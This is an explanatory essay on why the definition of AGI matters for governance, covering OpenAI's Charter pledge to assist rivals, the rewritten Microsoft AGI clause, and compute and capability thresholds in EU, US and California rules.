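# Why the definition of AGI matters for governance and safety commitments

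## Why does it matter how AGI is defined?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities at roughly the level of a human being. Researchers have never agreed on a much more exact definition, and for a long time the disagreement had few practical consequences. It began to matter when companies wrote AGI into their commitments. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pledged in 2018 to help a rival project that came close to AGI first, and until April 2026 some of Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Governments have mostly tied duties to other things, such as the amount of computing used to build a model. If a duty applies only once AI reaches a certain level, the definition of that level determines when, or whether, the duty takes effect.

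People can agree on how well a model performs and still disagree about whether it is AGI, as OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows. OpenAI reported that the model scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "for me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test for AGI, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

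Musser collected some of the rival views in a Scientific American article that September, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with language models because people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had made the same argument in 2023. Astra easily qualifies on that view. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person does and learn much better from it, a standard no current model meets.

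Suppose a law required any company with an AGI to admit government inspectors before release. If Agüera y Arcas is right, OpenAI would have been in breach since the first ChatGPT, and so would every other company that sells a chatbot, whereas on Bach's view the law would not yet apply to anyone. No such obligation depended on whether Astra counted as AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports an account in which reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

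### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is a stated condition that, when met, starts, changes or ends an obligation. Besides the condition, it needs a way to measure whether the condition has been met, someone who decides, and a consequence. Drink-driving law has all four: a blood alcohol limit, a breath or blood test, a court, and the loss of a licence. The limit only roughly tracks dangerous driving, since some people drive badly below it, but anyone can find out beforehand what it is.

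A definition of AGI usually supplies only the condition that triggers an obligation. Someone still has to decide which tests count, who interprets the results and what the company must then do. Lawmakers can also choose a condition other than AGI, such as a compute threshold or a capability threshold. A compute threshold applies when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A capability threshold applies when tests show that a model can do specified things.

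### The main definitions

OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, adopt a similar definition but concede that it leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Small changes in wording can considerably change which systems count as AGI. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, define AGI as systems that "match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work". This standard is easier to meet because systems only have to match humans, and because "cognitive" excludes physical work such as bricklaying.

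In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. If those forecasts were right, defining AGI by the first milestone rather than the second would make a duty tied to AGI begin 69 years earlier.

In 2023, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed defining AGI by levels instead of a single threshold. The published version, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and Fiedel, 2024), rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled human or does slightly better. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent"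 system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Under this scheme, the Go program AlphaGo was a narrow Virtuoso system, and ChatGPT was rated Emerging, the lowest level for general systems.

One of Google DeepMind's principles for defining AGI bears directly on legal duties. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*, a system counts as AGI once it has been shown to be capable of the required tasks, whether or not it is used in the real world. A model could therefore qualify before its developer releases it. Google DeepMind's names for the levels of AGI are still in use, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean "Competent AGI". However, the levels came without a set of tests. In March 2026, Burnell and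 Kelly of Google DeepMind wrote in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that the field still lacked empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence, and they launched a public competition to build some.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed attempt to make AGI measurable, defines it as a system that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and adapts human tests to machines. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% signifies AGI.

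| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit cannot solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2% | 4% |
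| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 is thus not AGI on this definition, and the table shows where it falls short. Its total, however, depends on the formula used. A plain average lets strength in mathematics make up for having no lasting memory at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that in people an extreme deficiency in one area usually impairs the whole, and it varies an exponent that controls how the ten scores combine. The geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores (the tenth root of their product) is zero, because one of them is zero.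 Defensible formulas can therefore place GPT-5 either halfway to AGI or nowhere near it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also stress that they offer a specification of tasks that anyone can assess by hand, rather than a fixed automatic test. In August 2026, their website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Another school, led by the researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, whatever it can already do.

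### How far the choice changes the answer

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares definitions of AGI as candidates for a public standard. The paper sorts them into five families by what they count: superiority on some set of tasks, economic substitution, position on a ladder like Google DeepMind's, psychometric parity, and efficiency in learning skills. A sixth position is that no threshold should be set. The paper rates each family high, partial or low on five criteria: whether competent people can turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome, whether it demands breadth, whether it is explicit about autonomy, whether it specifies whom the machine has to equal, and whether it keeps its meaning over time. The psychometric and skill-learning families score best, each with three high marks and two partial ones. Task superiority scores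 worst, with one partial mark and four low.

Aguilera Briones then tests the claim, which circulates in various forms, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the task-superiority family could certify it, and only if everyone accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The ladder rated the systems Emerging. The psychometric and skill-learning tests did not certify them, and the economic family was inconclusive for lack of evidence that AI had replaced labour on a large scale. The claim and the psychometric definition both use the well-educated adult as a yardstick, but they give opposite answers because the claim requires the machine to win on a selection of tasks, while the definition requires parity across the whole profile.

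Someone who believes the claim can reply that the stricter families of definitions set the wrong threshold, and that a system that does most of the work an educated adult is paid for should not also need an adult's memory to qualify. Aguilera Briones grants that this reply has force, but treats it as an argument about which definition should govern, and one that its proponents should make openly.

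The paper's general point, that the verdicts differ from family to family, is much harder to dispute than its individual scores. Its author chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that no second person has checked the scores. At least one looks debatable, because the paper treats the Charter's position on autonomy as unstated, although the Charter's definition begins with the words "highly autonomous". The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025, before Astra, so some of the verdicts may have changed since.

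Officials under pressure seem to run into the same problem. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a two-turn scenario from RAND's exercises, in which participants advise a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company crossed a performance threshold that it said represented AGI, and asked Washington for direct support. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how each defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response that would cut short the government's usual procedures.

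Sarma and colleagues write that the recommendations in the exercises, which they date to 2024, "varied dramatically" with the definition. The exercises were moderated discussions, not a controlled experiment. Girven, also of RAND, describes the format as a two-hour tabletop game, which the team had run 52 times across nine scenarios. Participants brought their own definitions, and a person already worried about China may favour a definition that makes the matter urgent. The exercises are therefore better evidence that definitions and recommendations are correlated than that one causes the other. Even so, the players had no means of telling whether the company's claim was true.

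### Five tests of a good trigger

The literature on thresholds suggests checking whether any proposed trigger can be measured, takes effect early enough, tracks the risk, and is hard to game, and whether a party without a stake decides if it has been met.

Aguilera Briones argues that a test can show that a model qualifies as AGI only if some possible result would show that it falls short. Sarma and colleagues want triggers tied to things people can observe. They suggest revising plans when an AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when AI systems automate more than half of AI research.

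Deciding when a duty should take effect is harder, because a company has an ability before its customers do, and customers have it before the economy changes. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing took two to four decades to appear after factories began to electrify. AI may spread much faster, but a duty triggered by economic effects would still start later than one triggered by capability or release, and a dangerous model can do harm well before then. Acting early risks false alarms. Aguilera Briones observes that these are tolerable in a rule meant to prevent harm but not in one meant to settle who has built AGI. A single definition used for both purposes will probably serve neither well.

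A precise condition may still fail to track the risk. A model could score zero for long-term memory and still be very good at breaking into computers. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities in hacking, biology or persuasion may come before AGI on any definition. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) similarly complained that definitions built on benchmarks (standard tests of AI) are poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They would rather watch for systems that can automate research, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes.

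Companies have a reason to stay just below any threshold that costs them money to cross, or to rush past it if crossing brings a reward. Thresholds based on computing power encourage this. Sarma and colleagues report two problems with benchmarks. Leading ones often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release, and test questions leak into training data. The researchers recommend a steady supply of new questions, some of them kept secret. Whoever claims to have built AGI also should not choose the tasks afterwards, because that makes a weak definition easy to satisfy.

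It also matters who decides whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones compares a definition whose author profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be sound, but outsiders have good reason to doubt it. Aguilera Briones proposes that every definition come with a record of who wrote it, who gains, who certifies the result, where one can appeal and who may change the rule. Sarma and colleagues also want evaluation to be based outside the leading laboratories. The two best-known verdicts on Astra came from the president of the company that sells the model and the head of a company that sells AI chips.

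### Is the word too vague for the job?

One response is to give up on the term. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) tabulates competing definitions, including one by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar that requires a machine to surpass the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, a much higher bar than matching the median adult. Aguilera Briones sees in AGI some of the marks of what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, a term that people dispute endlessly because using it involves judging as well as describing. If that is right, better test results will not end the argument. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that policy should be based on specific dangerous capabilities rather than an unspecified threshold for AGI. Seven months later, Dan Hendrycks led the work on the psychometric definition,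 so one can hold this view and still believe that AGI is measurable.

Yet the law has long worked with contested terms. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes, would make companies liable for harm from an AI system if they failed to take "reasonable care" in designing it. There is no formula for how much care is reasonable, so judges and juries decide. The same newsletter reports that a federal judge ruled that one company's chatbot was a "product", even though courts have not settled whether AI systems are products.

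The comparison with reasonable care is imperfect. Courts usually judge reasonable care after the harm, on the facts of one case, and with many earlier rulings to consult. A duty meant to prevent harm from AI has to begin before the harm, and there are no earlier rulings on what counts as AGI. A duty can still depend on a vague condition if a neutral body has the authority to interpret that condition and can do so in time. Without such a body, the company that would bear the duty is likely to be the first to say whether it applies.

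## What happened when OpenAI tied its promises to AGI?

OpenAI's two promises tied to AGI fared very differently. Its 2018 pledge to help a rival was still on its website in September 2026, but nothing suggests that OpenAI has ever acted on it. The other promise was a clause in its contract with Microsoft. A lot of money depended on that clause, and the two companies rewrote it until they had removed AGI from it.

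### The pledge to help a rival

OpenAI says in the Charter that it made the pledge because the last stage of AGI development might become a race that leaves too little time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success" within two years. The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI interprets these conditions itself.

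The Charter does not specify whose values a "value-aligned" project must share, or how it could prove that it does. In February 2026 Anthropic, the rival that makes Claude, refused to give the US government unfettered access to its AI for military use. OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War, as Desmarais recounts in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Some people will see Anthropic's refusal as proof of good values, and others will see it as a company overruling an elected government. OpenAI could adopt either view without contradicting the Charter.

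"Safety-conscious" is just as open to interpretation, because it can describe an attitude or a result. Any laboratory with a serious safety team qualifies if an attitude is enough, but perhaps none does if the project has to have made its AI safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On the stricter reading, OpenAI would have had no one to assist when Pachocki thought the race was going too fast.

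The remaining condition, "comes close", is the only one with a number attached. Unlike a blood alcohol limit, the number applies to a forecast rather than a measurement. Two well-informed people can look at the same evidence and put a rival's chances at 30% and 60%, and only the second would think the pledge applied. Later events would not settle who was right, since a 60% forecast leaves a 40% chance that AGI does not arrive. OpenAI would also have to guess about a competitor's unreleased models. "Success" means building AGI in the Charter's economic sense, so the forecast also depends on unsettled questions about which work counts and how much of it is "most".

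The advantage of a forecast is that it can start the duty early. A pledge meant to prevent a dangerous race would be useless if it took effect only after somebody had won. OpenAI could have kept this advantage and still let someone else make the forecast, such as a panel of outside forecasters with a published question and a date. Even then, OpenAI could accept the panel's number and choose a different trigger, because the Charter gives the two-year figure only as what a typical trigger "might be".

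### Had a rival already met the conditions?

daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises the argument that the pledge should already have taken effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been shortening his predictions for AGI until they pointed to roughly two years. Meanwhile, public rankings of AI models put OpenAI's flagship models behind those of Anthropic and Google. OpenAI therefore met its own stated condition and should stop competing. The argument is partly a way to expose the distance between the company's founding principles and its economic incentives, but it deserves an answer on its merits.

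The part about timing has become stronger. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points to an August 2026 interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right about how near AGI is, a rival with models about as good as OpenAI's very probably has a better-than-even chance of building it within two years.

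OpenAI could reply in several ways, however. Altman was forecasting his own company's progress, and the pledge applies only if someone else comes close "before we do". Rankings compare products already on sale and change with each release, so they are weak evidence about who will build AGI first. By September, Brockman thought OpenAI was already there, and on that view no rival could get there first. Also, the pledge is to assist a single project, but the argument puts two rivals, Anthropic and Google, ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI would have to choose between them, and the "value-aligned" criterion would give it little help.

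I would not call any of these replies decisive, but together they are enough to prevent anyone from showing that OpenAI broke its word.

 

The wording of a pledge like OpenAI's means that every company in a close race could sincerely conclude that the pledge did not apply. Two or three companies can each have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, and each can believe that it will get there first. The race that OpenAI feared in 2018 would then be well under way. OpenAI did go on competing. In April 2026 it told investors that its early spending on computing gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026).

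### Is the pledge still in force?

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). In it, OpenAI foresees working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but does not promise to stop competing or mention stepping aside for anyone. Desmarais reported the omission, writing in a heading that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five principles in the April document.

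The pledge was still on OpenAI's Charter page in mid-August, though, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September. OpenAI's website therefore had two statements of principle, only one of which included the pledge. The campaigners said that OpenAI had said little publicly about how it now regarded the obligation, and asked the company to confirm it and explain what preparations it had made.

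Whether anyone could enforce the pledge depends on OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* notes that, before the restructuring, the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The restructuring turned that arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

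The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes a commitment that the new company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), agrees to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". It is easy to check whether OpenAI has published the Charter, but the California wording less clearly requires the company to follow every pledge in it.

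The memorandum has some force because disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. But its only parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, so Anthropic probably could not use it to demand help. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before certain changes, including changes to the company's mission and to the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, but edits to the OpenAI Charter are not on that list. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published" at a web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever the page contains later.

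Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". It also concedes that the pledge does not legally bind the new company, because the pledge is not in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document.

An attorney general might also argue that whether to leave a dangerous race is a safety decision. The nonprofit's directors owe a duty to the mission, and the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. But OpenAI has not published its view of what "safety and security" covers. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but the memorandum gives it no express power to make the company assist a competitor. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board,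 according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026. California would have a straightforward complaint if OpenAI took the Charter down. But before making OpenAI help Anthropic, a judge would have to rule on Anthropic's values, safety and chances of success, which seems very unlikely.

### The proposal of November 2026

Altman and Brockman returned to the problem of racing on 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, this time writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI had promised in 2018 to give way on its own, but it now asked all the leading laboratories to accept limits together, so that cautious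 ones would not fall behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, according to OpenAI, its own pause in training and testing its most capable models that September came "at a real competitive cost".

The proposal does include a measure, called perplexity. A language model reads a text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Perplexity is one divided by the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) the model assigned to the pieces that actually came next. Lower scores are better. A score of 10 means the model was as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and Pachocki had published the company's scores a week earlier.

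Altman and Brockman suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not give a number, as a measurable trigger such as "no model may score below 5 on this text without proof of safeguards" would, so someone would have to work out what score corresponds to their condition. Constantin adds that the post does not settle who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

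That criticism fairly describes what currently binds OpenAI, but it is a little harsh on the idea. Outsiders can check a perplexity score far more easily than a forecast about a rival, if everyone uses the same text and no model was trained on it. It is less clear whether the score tracks danger, because companies teach models many practical skills after they learn to predict text. Two models with similar scores could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

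### The Microsoft AGI clause

The AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft began as a limit on what OpenAI would sell. On 22 July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing them to market. According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would be void once OpenAI achieved AGI. This left OpenAI free not to commercialise AGI if that would be better for humanity, according to Not For Private Gain.

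The only public definition at the time was in the Charter, and it is too loose for a contract of this size. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement contained a different definition, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under that definition, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The agreement is undisclosed, and neither company's public announcements include the figure.

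The definition makes more sense as protection for investors than as a description of AI. OpenAI's early investors had agreed to a ceiling on their profits, so Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI's technology could generate enough profit to pay investors everything they were due. The definition is only weakly linked to general intelligence, because a company could earn $100 billion from a very popular product of modest intelligence, while a system able to do most human work might earn much less if competitors drove prices down. Applying the definition would also have taken some judgement. As reported, it required only that the systems be able to generate the profits, so someone would have had to forecast future earnings.

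OpenAI and Microsoft published new terms on 28 October 2025. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to OpenAI (2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. The announcement gives no figure for these thresholds but describes them as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

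On 27 February 2026, the two companies stated that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The statement confirmed that the contract defined AGI, but not that the definition was still the reported $100 billion. On 27 April, they announced terms under which AGI no longer affected the payments.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
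|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |

The April announcement describes OpenAI's payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and notes that The Verge concluded the same. In September, Brockman reportedly said that the term AGI no longer had a contractual trigger attached, which supports their conclusion.

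### Who gained from declaring AGI?

Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, along with Microsoft's exclusive rights and access to new research methods. This gave OpenAI good reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft good reason to dispute the declaration. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI reduced this conflict slightly. For each dollar OpenAI stopped paying it, Microsoft would have lost about 73 cents, ignoring tax, because it owned a share of the money OpenAI kept. Microsoft also had one reason to welcome a declaration, which would have ended the compute thresholds on its own AGI work.

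The panel solved the most obvious problem, because OpenAI could no longer end its payments simply by announcing AGI. But the published terms don't specify who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see, how long they could take, whether the losing side could appeal, or how AGI was defined. If the definition was still the reported one about profits, the panel would have needed expertise in accounting at least as much as in AI.

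The published terms also gave the panel no power to act before OpenAI declared AGI. That weakness was tolerable in a contract that rewarded OpenAI for declaring AGI, but it would be serious in a safety rule, because the company would then gain by not declaring it.

Both companies eventually preferred to drop the clause. Siegler recounts that Microsoft had threatened to sue over OpenAI's deal with Amazon, which Microsoft believed violated its exclusive rights. *An amicable split between OpenAI and Microsoft* describes the April agreement as a trade in which OpenAI escaped exclusivity and Microsoft got the clause removed. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. Dates and a cap on payments are much easier to apply than a definition of AGI, and they work better for dividing revenue.

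They do not serve the clause's original purpose, which was to keep AGI out of a commercial licence. OpenAI had already abandoned that purpose in October 2025, when it extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI. The announcement's only condition on those rights was "appropriate safety guardrails", which it did not define.

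## Why do governments use compute or dangerous abilities instead of AGI?

Payment terms can depend on dates, but a safety rule has to identify particular AI systems, so its trigger must be a property of those systems. Governments have mainly chosen compute and capability thresholds, which officials can apply without deciding whether any system is AGI.

### Estimating training compute

A language model contains adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software adjusts them to improve the model's predictions of each next piece of text, called a token. Each prediction takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

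training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the US government's 2023 threshold of 10²⁶.

Some newer models use only part of their parameters on each token, so only that part counts in the formula. The formula leaves out the computation added by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the better ones.

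### The rules that use it

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report to the government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with its security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order included no explanation for this thousandfold difference, but a specialised biology model could plausibly be dangerous while still quite small. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

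The EU's AI Act bases its strictest duties for general-purpose models on ability, although people often describe it as having a compute threshold. These duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as test results and the number of business users.

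The Commission can change the figure, but it was still 10²⁵ in August 2026, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The threshold for high-impact capabilities rises automatically as the best models improve, while the compute figure stays the same until someone amends it. The longer it goes unchanged, the more models it will cover that are far from the most advanced.

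California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, again sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts any later fine-tuning toward the total. Every developer that trains a model above that threshold must publish a report on each new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

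| Rule | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | Separate reporting rule for very large computing clusters | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developers can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models | From August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | From January 2026 |

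The revenue test protects start-ups and universities from paperwork they could not easily afford. But it measures a developer's ability to pay for compliance, and a company with little revenue can have a model just as dangerous as a large company's.

### The case for counting compute

A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so it can calculate in advance whether a model will cross a compute threshold. Tests of ability can't do this, because there is no model to test until training is under way. Outsiders can check the developer's figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Two engineers may get answers that differ by about a fifth, but that rarely changes whether a model crosses the threshold. Brockman and Bach, by contrast, could study the same model and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

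A compute threshold also exempts small developers almost automatically. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run. Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. A developer spending that much can probably afford to file the required reports.

Compute thresholds are useful only if compute is related to danger. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, but the main dispute is over how far regulators can rely on that relationship.

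### The case against

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and gave examples of small models beating much larger ones. Llama 3 8B (2024) easily outperformed Falcon 180B (2023). By the formula above, the Llama model took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, less than a fifth of Falcon's roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴.

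The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that pace continued, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would take only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by October 2026, which is below the EU's threshold. The estimate is rough. If the compute needed halved only every 14 months, the slow end of Epoch's range, it would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still above the threshold. At either rate, the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year.

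Developers can also save compute through distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computing. The AI Act's preamble tries to account for this by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data. But a developer that distils a competitor's model cannot know how much computing went into it, and has little reason to find out. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that US officials are complaining more loudly about Chinese companies distilling American models.

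The training total also omits the computing that a model uses after training. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have improved results by letting models work on a problem for longer before they answer. A user can also run many copies together, and De Mooy points out that neither a FLOP count nor a test of a single model captures the risks of agents that share tools and call on one another.

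### How far the replies succeed

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, accept most of these limits in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They recommend using compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, and other evidence to decide what developers must do. De Mooy similarly calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". Errors are less serious when compute is used this way, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to submit a notification and run some tests. This approach also doesn't assume that a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10²⁶ operations.

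Defenders of compute thresholds can also point out that greater efficiency helps the largest developers too. If everyone can do twice as much with the same compute, the company with the most compute will still usually reach a new ability first, and its model will be above the threshold when it does. This is a good reply for the first model with a dangerous ability, but the threshold would still miss a small model that anyone can download and that has the same ability two years later.

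A compute threshold low enough to catch a small distilled model would also catch hundreds of models that nobody worries about. Hooker suggested thresholds that change as the field advances, for example by covering only the top few per cent of new models, and a risk index that includes compute among other measures. De Mooy would combine compute with tests for dangerous abilities, checks for important changes after training, and consideration of how widely and in what form a developer releases the model. The EU already does some of this by letting the Commission consider factors other than the FLOP count.

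Each additional measure requires some of the same judgement that made AGI awkward to use. For example, someone has to decide how to weigh a worrying test result against a small user base. But whether a model can help a novice attack a power station is still a much narrower question than whether it is generally intelligent.

### America's secret capability threshold

By June 2026 the US government had switched from singling out AI models by compute to singling them out by hacking ability. In April, Anthropic had announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It tells agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director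 of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

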